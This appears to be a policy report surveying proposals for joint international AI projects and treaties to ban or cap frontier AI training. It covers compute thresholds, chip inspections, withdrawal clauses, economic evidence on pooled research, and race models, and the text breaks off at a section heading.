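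To limit the concentration of power, Forethought proposes that several democracies share control of the project under temporary terms, which they would have to renegotiate within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Each government would demand safeguards because it feared the others. Belfield adds that power is already concentrated, because only four or five companies and their partners can afford frontier training. Even so, going from about four projects to one would remove the checks that those companies put on each other. Brundage wants to separate control of the AI from the place that hosts it, with public input on the rules and perhaps some decision-makers chosen by lot. He has not worked out how the people in control would overrule a government with soldiers at the data centre.

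Allied control protects against dictatorship better than national control does, but in Forethought's version that protection depends on whether eight allies could restrain the country with most of the votes and half of the computing power.

#### A single point of failure

A single well-placed thief could steal everything from a joint AI project. Klaus Fuchs was the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States. He was a British citizen, and Britain, a US ally, had sent him to work on the project. Belfield mentions that the memory of Fuchs makes Americans wary of letting allies in.

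One joint project would probably be easier to protect from theft than five competing ones, whose owners lose time and staff to every precaution. Protecting even one would be hard. RAND grades the security of model weights from level 1 to level 5, and resisting a determined state takes level 4 or 5. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached level 3. Brundage would also compartmentalize research secrets so that one defector could not take them all.

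Splitting the weights, as Forethought suggests, is more speculative. The project would need to use its models every day, and chips normally decrypt weights before computing with them. Brundage pointed out around the end of 2024 that a full-sized model did not fit in the specially protected parts of the chips then available.

Mistakes are harder to guard against than theft. If the only project wrongly decides that a system is safe, no competitor can notice the error, and secrecy keeps out most independent critics. Belfield notes that secrecy helped create false alarms in the Cold War, such as the American fear of a "missile gap". He recommends protection for whistleblowers and oversight by Congress and the courts. Brundage would make everything fairly open except the weights and some research methods.

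#### The companies would refuse

Buying the leading AI companies would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would mean years in court. Many of their employees hold shares whose value depends on profits from AI. Belfield therefore rules out nationalisation and lets companies invest in the partnership and profit from it. Forethought would hire one or more of the companies to build the AI and pay for larger training runs than they could afford themselves.

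A joint project could suit the company that won the contract. The losers would have to give up frontier training while a competitor did it with public money, and they would probably lobby hard against the treaty. Dividing the contract among all the companies would reduce the opposition but preserve some of the rivalry that the project was supposed to end.

Brundage's approach is more gradual. One company would commit 1% of its computing power, another would match it, and the first would then raise its share to 3%. Companies could also sign agreements that took effect only once enough others had joined. These steps limit what each company risks at the start, but they leave the hardest commitment, giving up an independent frontier project, until last. Governments might have to exempt the companies from competition law.

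#### Less competition in safety work

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that many independent groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one centralised project. As a fallback, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though the network would be harder to secure.

Brundage argues the opposite. The best safety engineer in the world now helps only one company, possibly not the one with the most dangerous system. In a joint project, experts from every company could attack each other's models to find flaws. The Human Genome Project partly supports this, since its centres checked one another's data while still competing for grants. Several teams inside one project seem better than a single team, and the exclusive plans could all allow them. It's less clear whether managers would keep funding a team that repeatedly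 told them to stop.

#### A distraction from limits

Some campaigners for binding limits think governments shouldn't spend time on a joint project at all, because political will and enforcement are lacking rather than research. They expect that governments would in practice build another laboratory trying to catch up, which would do little for safety. A pause combined with a merger of all the leading companies would help, in their view, but has almost no chance of happening. They would rather have states agree on forbidden uses and capabilities now and set up an inspectorate afterwards.

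This criticism is largely right about the European and middle-power plans, as far as pacing is concerned. It is weaker against Belfield's plan, which starts with national regulation, an international inspection agency and an agreement on chips, and adds the joint project only afterwards. A government that followed his sequence would have much of what the campaigners want in place before it trained any joint model. Forethought also gives a modest reason to prepare designs that look unrealistic today: a sudden shock could make leaders want a project within weeks.

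As the objection shows, every exclusive plan controls the pace of AI development mainly through its ban on outside efforts, which governments could adopt without the project. A joint project lets them offer benefits such as access and profits to countries that accept the ban, and it provides a place to continue research. Whether that is worth the concentration of power depends on how much harder it would be to get countries to sign a ban without those benefits.

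### Why AI is harder to pool than a reactor or a genome

A joint AI project would begin behind private companies unless it absorbed them, because they already have the researchers, the computers and the best models. By contrast, governments started ITER and the International Space Station in fields where hardly any private company could compete, and the public genome project began eight years before its private competitor, Celera. AI companies' home governments also count on them for tax revenue and military strength, which governments did not expect from a map of the genome.

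AI development doesn't need a shared site either. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER as projects that control a technology by concentrating it in one place, but ITER's members are free to build their own reactors, and several are doing so. AI training can take place wherever there are enough chips and electricity, and even, more slowly, across several sites. In one experiment that Belfield cites, spreading the training of a small model over separate sites made it 1.7 to 2.3 times slower. A slowdown of that size wouldn't stop a determined government that had left the project.

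Countries stay in ITER partly because each makes parts that the others can't quickly replace. Dependence on one another for chips could similarly keep countries in an AI project. The United States needs Dutch machines and East Asian factories, and the countries that supply them rely on American designs and military protection. This would work only while the dependence lasted, and both the United States and China are trying to make more of their own chips.

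The biggest difference is that a member leaving a joint AI project can take the results with it. A member leaving ITER can't take a working reactor, but someone could copy a model's weights onto storage devices, and researchers remember the methods that produced them. A project that aims to keep a lead also can't publish everything, as the genome centres could. Even its safety research could be risky to share. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that a technique for getting the same ability from a smaller, safer model might also make the largest existing models much more powerful.

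MAGIC would therefore forbid its scientists to do similar work after leaving and threaten them with prison if they revealed secrets. Such rules are familiar in weapons laboratories, but AI researchers, who now move freely between companies and countries, would be hard to persuade to accept them. Losing the best researchers would shorten MAGIC's lead.

### Steps taken by December 2026

No government appears to have founded an exclusive AI project or formally proposed one. When Forethought published its design in January 2026, it said it did not plan to continue that line of research. Amodei's plan for pacing and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would both regulate separate developers without merging them. Trump's opposition to international limits rules out, for now, the United States, the one member that Forethought, Brundage and Belfield all regard as essential.

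Europe has done more, but its aim is to catch up. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, has called for a CERN-like institution for AI. The EU has also committed more than €20 billion to shared computing, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each. When Abecassis and colleagues wrote, these were planned for 2027. A joint project could use those machines, but so could universities and companies with no interest in pacing AI.

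## Proposals to prohibit or cap advanced AI by treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has written the most detailed text for a ban without a joint project. Its leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty of fifteen articles. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the ban might have to last for decades.

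### What the MIRI draft would ban

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft adds a presumption that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to work out a developer's purpose, whereas under the Biological Weapons Convention they would.

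The main limits apply to the number of operations used in training. Developers could train freely below 10²² operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to hand over their code and data for review, use only methods from an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal, except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

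The upper limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computing as the limit allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. People could keep using those models, because many are already public and cannot be recalled, but they could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

The draft also restricts research on better general methods for training AI, ways of training a model across many scattered computers, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Work on a single application, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing would fail without these restrictions.

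Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus. It could amend the treaty for every member, while the others could only make recommendations. The council would also have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either country could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Soviet Union's veto in the Security Council gave it similar protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft is stronger than that convention because inspectors would always be present at declared data centres, and both countries would receive all the data and could check it against their own intelligence. However, either country could still block the inspection of a suspected undeclared site, which is where surprise inspections matter most.

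### What inspectors could see

AI chips are much easier to police than microbes. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three firms make most of the specialized memory they need. Treaty members would track every new chip from the factory to a declared site. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

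The draft measures computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. This table combines the authors' figures for training time with their estimates of how easily governments could find a hidden cluster. The last column scales the figures up to 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's plan for a joint project.

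| H100s in the cluster | Ease of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | Under 3 hours | About 4 months |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 1.2 days | About 3 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | About 32 years |
| 100 | Becoming quite difficult | 4 months | About 320 years |
| 16 | Allowed without monitoring | 2 years | About 2,000 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in less than two weeks, and intelligence services might never find it because its chips would draw only about 0.7 megawatts. The same cluster would need decades for a run of 10²⁷ operations. With the methods of 2025, inspectors would therefore be more likely to miss the less dangerous violations.

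The starting inventory would be a weak point. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and each government would suspect the other of holding chips back. The timetable is also optimistic. The treaty text gives members 120 days to find and declare every cluster above the 16-chip limit, but under the paper's schedule the smallest ones would not be registered until the second year.

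Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Companies could still run existing models for customers, often in the same buildings where they used to train new ones. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could install slow cables that allow a model to run but make training impractical. They could also measure power use or repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Controls built into the chips would be less intrusive, but robust versions were still two to five years away when the draft was written. Until they are ready, the draft relies on people and cameras at the site, and chips that nobody can check would have to stay switched off.

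Better methods leave much less evidence than chips do. A researcher can have an idea at home and test it on a small computer. The draft would have governments interview AI researchers, track their jobs, put auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Monitoring researchers is manageable because the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A large secret programme would struggle to keep that many people quiet. But Scher and colleagues concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

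### How a fixed cap loses force

A cap on computing weakens over time even if nobody cheats. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount. At that rate, after t years, a training run at the cap reaches a level of ability that would have required 3ᵗ times as much computing at the start.

After five years the factor is 243. It reaches 100, the ratio between the draft's two thresholds, after a little over four years. A run of 10²² operations, which someone with 16 chips can finish in about a week without telling anyone, would then produce a model as capable as one the treaty had originally banned. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would also become a serious threat, because after four years it could match the results of the 32-year run in less than five months.

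Progress in methods isn't always that steady. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is almost two years' worth of progress, and inspectors would have had little warning of it.

Governments could keep lowering the cap, and most proposals include a procedure for this. The draft's technical body could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which both the United States and China would have to agree. But each lower cap would bring more and smaller computers under the rules, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's machines. The research ban is meant to prevent this by slowing the progress.

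That ban has become harder to enforce since 2025. The proposal concentrates on training and lets companies run existing models fairly freely, because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. It also warns that a treaty signed after AI could automate much of its own development would have to control how people use models as well. METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that this point is close or has already passed. A government could obey every limit on training while thousands of copies of an existing model searched for better methods on declared chips. To catch that, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, which would expose far more commercial and military secrets than counting chips does.

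### Outsiders and members who leave

The authors estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so the draft is meant to stop everyone.

Members could trade AI chips with each other but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. This would give other countries a reason to join, because only members could own large clusters. If a country went ahead anyway, members would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Any member could do this on its own judgement if it had credible evidence, including against another member, and the council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise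 in advance not to retaliate.

The threat would be believable against a small country without powerful allies, but much less so against one with nuclear weapons. It also depends on good intelligence. In 2003 the United States wrongly believed that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, and a hidden data centre could be as hard to confirm. Scher and colleagues list precedents such as the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They point out that precedents show only that governments can carry out such attacks, not that the attacks will work.

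A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to give up or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms are even stricter than ITER's, but like ITER's, they only work if someone enforces them. A government that had decided to race would be unlikely to give up its chips first. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. It suggests stronger guarantees that governments could add, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

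### A treaty that allows development to continue

Other proposals would let developers exceed the limit if they satisfied a regulator. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty". National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold and test any model above it during training. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private firms would check developers' security and management, and cloud providers would report large customers.

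The reviewed proposals disagree widely about where regulation should start, with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 10,000. Some of the disagreement comes from what the thresholds trigger, since a threshold for an audit can be lower than one for a ban.

A conditional treaty places fewer demands on governments and companies, so they would probably find it easier to accept. But it depends on tests that don't yet exist. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A model that can't perform a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may or may not be dangerous. An institute would often have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to stop a project worth billions, possibly one run by a company from its own country. A cap on computing is a cruder measure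 of danger, but everyone can agree on whether a developer has exceeded it.

The proposals also differ in how they treat joint projects. Under a treaty drafted by Tolga Bilge, only a joint laboratory could train models above 10²³ operations, and it could not go beyond 2.5 × 10²⁵. Scholefield and colleagues would give an international institute no exemption. In the MIRI draft, one suggested condition for lifting the ban is a globally monitored joint project that proceeds with due caution, alongside a years-long record of success in alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse.

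This order avoids a risk in Forethought's plan, under which governments would speed up AI first and hope to pause later. But the benefits of a joint project would arrive too late to persuade anyone to sign. Under the MIRI draft, a country would give up frontier AI now in return for access to existing models and a possible share in something much later.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

Several of these treaties would create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA monitors over 700 nuclear facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, which shows that large-scale inspection of civilian industry is possible. It also helps countries with peaceful nuclear technology, which gives them something in return for admitting inspectors.

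*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most stress its limits. The agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules. AI changes faster than international bodies usually respond, private companies lead its development, and governments have never agreed on its dangers as they did on those of the atomic bomb after Hiroshima. Inspectors can also measure uranium, whereas software is easy to copy and hide.

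Supporters reply that inspectors should watch the chips instead of the software. Mauricio Baker, in a work that Hatz reviews, concludes that verification could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare early. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controlling chips, but they point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation. Nuclear technology also has no equivalent to publishing a trained model, which anyone can then copy. Inspectors could slow the training of new systems but could do very little about a model whose weights were already public.

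There is also a political objection. According to Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. The Baruch Plan failed earlier, when one side was ahead. If that is right, American and Chinese leaders would need to see AI as a danger to themselves before an agency could do much. Technical work on inspections would help them act on that belief but would not persuade them of it.

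Hatz defends the analogy anyway. She argues that it offers precise concepts such as deterrence, warnings from past failures, and a way to discuss ambitious plans, even if AI doesn't closely resemble nuclear weapons. This is a fair reason to study the history but weak support for any particular proposal, because a comparison that is useful whether or not the two cases are alike can't show that an institution would work for AI. Some of the scholars she reviews also warn that the nuclear age is a single case, which could easily have gone differently.

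### How a ban would end

Governments may refuse to sign a ban if they can't see how it would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) examines how eight existing agreements deal with this. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose. Instead, they mostly set out how a member can leave.

| Agreement | Intended duration | Notice to leave | Who has left |
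|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | About 14 years at least | 2 years | Japan, which ended it for everyone |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, though many members dispute this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
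| Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 1 year | Nobody |

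(The study gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the treaty's text says three.)

The treaty banning nuclear weapons has kept all its members partly because no nuclear-armed state has joined. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, President Bush cited possible attacks by terrorists and rogue states, none of which were parties to it. China's missiles also contributed to the end of the INF Treaty, which China had not joined. An AI agreement between the leading powers could also collapse if a third country began to catch up.

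Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI ban by how accurately they track the real danger, how easily everyone can tell that they have been met, how much freedom they leave each government, and whether earlier treaties have used them. No condition does well on all four criteria.

A fixed end date is the simplest condition for ending a ban and has plenty of precedent, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition but is hard to define. Finke suggests a panel of experts, who might judge whether specific problems had been solved, but governments may be unwilling to let a panel decide. A period without AI accidents is easy to check, but it is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built, and anyone who wanted the ban to continue could deliberately cause an accident.

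The founding of a joint AI project would also be easy to confirm, but it would reduce the danger only indirectly, and the project would still have to decide when it was safe to go further. If the treaty named a country that had to take part, that country could prolong the ban by staying out.

Finke recommends five-year limits while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. If members couldn't agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This makes the ban easier to sign, but it gives a lot of power to any government that wants it to lapse, because that government only has to keep disagreeing. The MIRI draft requires American and Chinese consent for changes, so a deadlock would keep the ban in force. A government would prefer Finke's rule if it expects to win a race and the MIRI rule if it expects to fall behind.

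#### The four-month notice period

Finke would also let a member leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously well behind, has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit but still has to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when building began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. Four months would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, so most of them require longer notice.

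The argument assumes that members can neither prevent nor predict an outsider's chip purchases. If they tracked chips as closely as the MIRI draft requires, they would learn of such purchases much earlier and could accept a longer period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

A short notice period is also risky when the country leaving is itself the main threat. If the United States gave notice, it would already have its data centres, and China would have four months to prepare. The MIRI draft would protect the remaining members much better because it requires 12 months' notice and the removal of the departing country's chips before it leaves. But a country that had given up its chips could not respond to a threat from outside the treaty, which is what Finke's clause is meant to allow. No single notice period can serve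 both purposes, so a treaty would need either separate rules for the two cases or enough control over chips to make an outside threat unlikely.

### The pause debate in December 2026

Public calls for a ban began well before this year's acceleration. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement asking for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. Scher and colleagues thought that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough at the time to agree to a halt.

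On 6 December 2026 Dario Amodei, whose earlier essays had argued for pacing and against a pause, said he would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China. He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He opposed a pause by only Anthropic or only the American industry. *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that he thought a lasting pause even less likely and a worldwide slowdown more realistic.

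Amodei's conditions are reasonable if the American lead is only six or seven months, as Scher and colleagues and Finke both assume. They also require very little of Anthropic for now. A company can safely support a pause it never expects to happen, while its competitors and its own researchers carry on. Amodei has done somewhat more than express support, since Anthropic has postponed its next large training run from November to January. But a verifiable pause would require something like the MIRI draft, with Chinese inspectors inside American data centres, and neither he nor any government has proposed that.

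China had responded to the Anthropic CEO's statement by 8 December, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Only the US government can negotiate on the country's behalf, however, so this exchange was not a negotiation. President Trump's opposition to international limits makes the US unlikely to open one for now.

The UN secretary-general's December appeal concerned biological weapons, including those made with the help of AI, and governments could act on it without limiting AI training. Britain's proposed Manchester Compact, which Amodei supports, would also allow training to continue. Governments might accept either more readily in 2027 than a cap on computing, but neither would slow frontier AI development much unless the talks led to limits that the United States and China would let each other check.

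## Whether pooling slows research, and whether a slow project invites rivals

Until the United States and China agree to check each other's AI training, a joint project could control the pace of AI only through its own speed and its lead over outsiders. Economists have found mixed results when competitors in other industries pool their research, so a shared AI project would not necessarily be slow, as ITER has been.

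### What pooling does to research

Partners that share results don't each have to pay for the same experiment, and together they can afford bigger ones. Both effects should speed research up. But a partner that will receive everyone else's results has less reason to produce its own, no longer has a rival to beat, and must negotiate before it acts.

The largest study, Lampe and Moser's *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (2013), examined patent pools, in which competing firms combine their patents so that each can use them all. It covered pools that formed in 20 American industries during the 1930s, when the government barely enforced competition law. The study compared 433 narrow fields of technology that contained a pooled patent with 828 closely related fields that had none. Before the pools formed, patenting followed similar trends in both groups. Afterwards, inventors filed 14%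 fewer applications for each additional patent in the pool. The effect grew from about 9% in the first five years to about 17% later. The fall was still 11% when the study gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited, so the missing patents were not mostly trivial.

Almost all of the decline came in fields where the pool had combined patents from competing firms, which suggests that weaker competition caused it. In colour film, for example, Eastman Kodak and Technicolor were separately trying to replace an expensive three-strip process with a single strip of film until they pooled their patents in 1934. The work then slowed. The government broke up the pool in 1948 and 1950, and Kodak soon brought out its single-strip film. The share of films made in colour rose from 20% in 1950 to 58% in 1954.

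Pool members filed only about 3% of the patents, and leaving theirs out hardly changes the estimate. The pools therefore seem to have discouraged outsiders, who risked facing all the members together in court. A joint AI project would have that effect only if it had some power over outsiders, such as exclusivity, which is meant to discourage them.

A patent pool combines legal rights and leaves each firm to do its own research, whereas Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, did joint research. Fourteen companies formed it in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japan, and the US Defense Department paid almost half of its annual budget of about $200 million. *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) compared research spending at 71 chip firms, including six Sematech members, between 1970 and 1993. After controlling for each firm's past spending and age and for industry-wide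 swings, it estimated that membership cut a firm's research spending by about 1.4% of its sales, or about $300 million a year in total.

Irwin and Klenow think Sematech's members got the same research for less money because they stopped duplicating each other's work. Their estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to be useful. Intel paid about $17 million a year and believed it saved $200 million to $300 million through better production. But three members had left by early 1993, complaining that Sematech was giving grants to equipment makers instead of developing processes for more advanced chips.

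In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) found substantial errors in how Irwin and Klenow had reported their results. Flamm and Wang corrected the errors, added more firms and extended the data to 1998. Their estimates still suggest that members spent somewhat less on research, but the margins of error are very large. They put more trust in the fact that the remaining members kept paying for Sematech after the government subsidy ended in 1996. Companies that compete hard can evidently find joint research worth paying for. But Sematech left its members free to do their own research, so it provides little evidence about a project that would replace their laboratories.

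Weapons programmes are politically closer to an AI project, because the partners are governments. In *The future of the European defense firm*, the British defence economist Keith Hartley (2023) gives the example of two countries that each need 200 aircraft. If they build one type together, each pays half the development cost, and the larger order might cut the production cost of each aircraft by 10%. In practice, each government wants a share of the advanced work for its own industry, so partners may build duplicate test centres and assembly lines. They also have to negotiate what the aircraft should do, when they need it and who pays. Britain's National Audit Office (2011) called the arrangements for managing the Typhoon, a fighter built by four countries, "complex and inefficient".

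Working separately can waste a lot of money too. In *The Economics of Smart Defense*, Hartley counted eight competing types of combat aircraft within NATO. If the buyers had all chosen one type, they would have paid a single development bill for more than 2,500 aircraft.

Defence economists use a rule of thumb that total development cost rises with the square root of the number of partners, and development time with the cube root. Four partners would then pay twice as much in total as one country alone, or half as much each, and wait about 1.6 times as long. *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) tested this rule and found no evidence that more partners lengthened development. Its sample was small and its data were poor, so it may have missed a real delay. It also compared Airbus, a European collaboration, with Boeing and reached a similar conclusion.

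The leading AI companies train similar models separately, and a merged project could put all of their chips into one larger run. That would speed up frontier development, which is the initial aim of Forethought's plan for a temporary monopoly. If the merger ended the rivalry between the companies, the patent evidence suggests that progress would gradually slow. Members would probably argue over where to put data centres and whether to release each system, though they would not need to divide a model among national factories as they do a fighter jet.

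None of these studies found that pooling halved the pace of research. ITER is far behind schedule, but it has to fit together heavy parts from seven members. If a joint AI project ran at half the frontier's pace, that would most likely be by its members' choice rather than by accident.

### How a race affects caution

A project that decides to go slowly must consider how its rivals will respond. The best-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a caution level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is the probability that its AI is safe, so a caution of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of a disaster for everyone.

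A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the level of caution that serves it best, given what the others are doing. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, they all choose a caution of μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. They therefore take less care as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) rises, and more care as skill counts for more (μ). If every team knows every team's skill, the leader's caution equals its lead in skill over the second team, divided by e. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster when μ and e are both 1.

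| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, a team with no competitor would choose full caution, so the risk would be zero. Merging five teams into two therefore helps much less than removing the last rival. If a joint project absorbed every American company but left one serious Chinese competitor, the modeled risk would still be 50 to 67%.

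In the model, openness can raise the risk because a team that knows its lead is narrow gives up caution to protect it. Whether it does depends partly on what the teams already know, which matters for any treaty that relies on inspections. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the formulas give a 50% chance of a safe outcome if nobody knows anything, 22% if each team knows only its own skill, and 33% if everyone knows everything. Real companies have a fair idea of their own abilities, so in this example, revealing those abilities to each other would raise the chance of a safe outcome from 22% to 33%.

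A third team slightly reduces the risk instead of raising it if each team knows only its own skill and enmity is below about one-seventh. The best of three teams is likely to be more skilled than the best of two, so it can be more cautious.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the first AI built determines the whole outcome, that full caution always works, and that teams choose their level of caution once, without learning from accidents or making agreements. Later work changes some of these assumptions.

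*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2020) models a race in which teams pay to compete whether they win or lose. Only the strongest teams take part, so the number of serious competitors stays small even when the prize is enormous. That describes the present industry better than a count of everyone who claims to be in the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on AI as capable as people, but hardly any of them could have led the race.

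*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models a race in which teams repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe work. Unsafe work is faster, but a team that has an accident can lose all its gains. When the prize is close, reckless teams tend to win, and regulation helps if the risk of an accident is moderate. If the risk is high enough, teams work safely without regulation. When the prize is far away, regulation can do harm by discouraging worthwhile risks. These results depend on accidents hurting mainly the team that causes them, which would not be true of a disaster that affected everyone.

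In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing to superintelligence would be so dangerous that each government should prefer restraint, provided it trusts the other to hold back too. They therefore dispute the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If they are right, verification would help a great deal, because mistrust would be the main obstacle. But their argument requires leaders to believe in the danger. President Trump's remark that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, suggests that he sees the payoffs differently.

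### How long a slow project keeps its lead

A lead lasts longer if the outsider moves more slowly than the frontier does now. If a project has a lead of L months and runs at a fraction s of the frontier's present pace, an outsider running at a fraction k of that pace catches up after L/(k − s) months. The outsider never catches up if k is smaller than s.

Finke assumes American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the project starts with that lead and runs at 0.5 times the frontier's pace while the outsider runs at 0.8 times, the lead lasts 7/0.3 months, or about 23. If the outsider runs at only 0.4 times the frontier's pace, the project stays ahead indefinitely. These speeds are illustrative, since nobody knows how fast either would go, and the result depends heavily on them.

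| Speed of the project | Outsider at 1.0 | Outsider at 0.8 | Outsider at 0.6 | Outsider at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 28 months | 140 months | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 23 months | 70 months | Never |
| 0.25 | 9 months | 13 months | 20 months | 47 months |
| 0 (a full stop) | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months | 18 months |

Only part of the time before the outsider catches up is extra time for safety work, because the project would have needed the rest to make the same progress at the frontier's pace. In the 23-month case, that progress would have taken nearly 12 months, so the project gains a little under 12 months.

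When the outsider runs at the full frontier pace, the gain is always seven months, however slowly the project goes. The project can take those months in one long pause or spread them over a gentle slowdown. When the outsider is slower, a gentle slowdown gains more in total than a full stop. Against an outsider at 0.8 of the frontier pace, a full stop gains about nine months, and running at three-quarters speed gains 35. But those 35 months are spread over almost 12 years, and a short stop just before a dangerous system might be worth more.

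An outsider without suitable data centres would also lose time at the start building them. The fastest construction so far took four months, and Finke gives 12 months as the fastest plan for a one-gigawatt site. If the outsider made no progress while building and then moved at a pace of 0.8, the project's lead would last 34 to 55 months instead of 23.

### Leaks, theft and AI that does research

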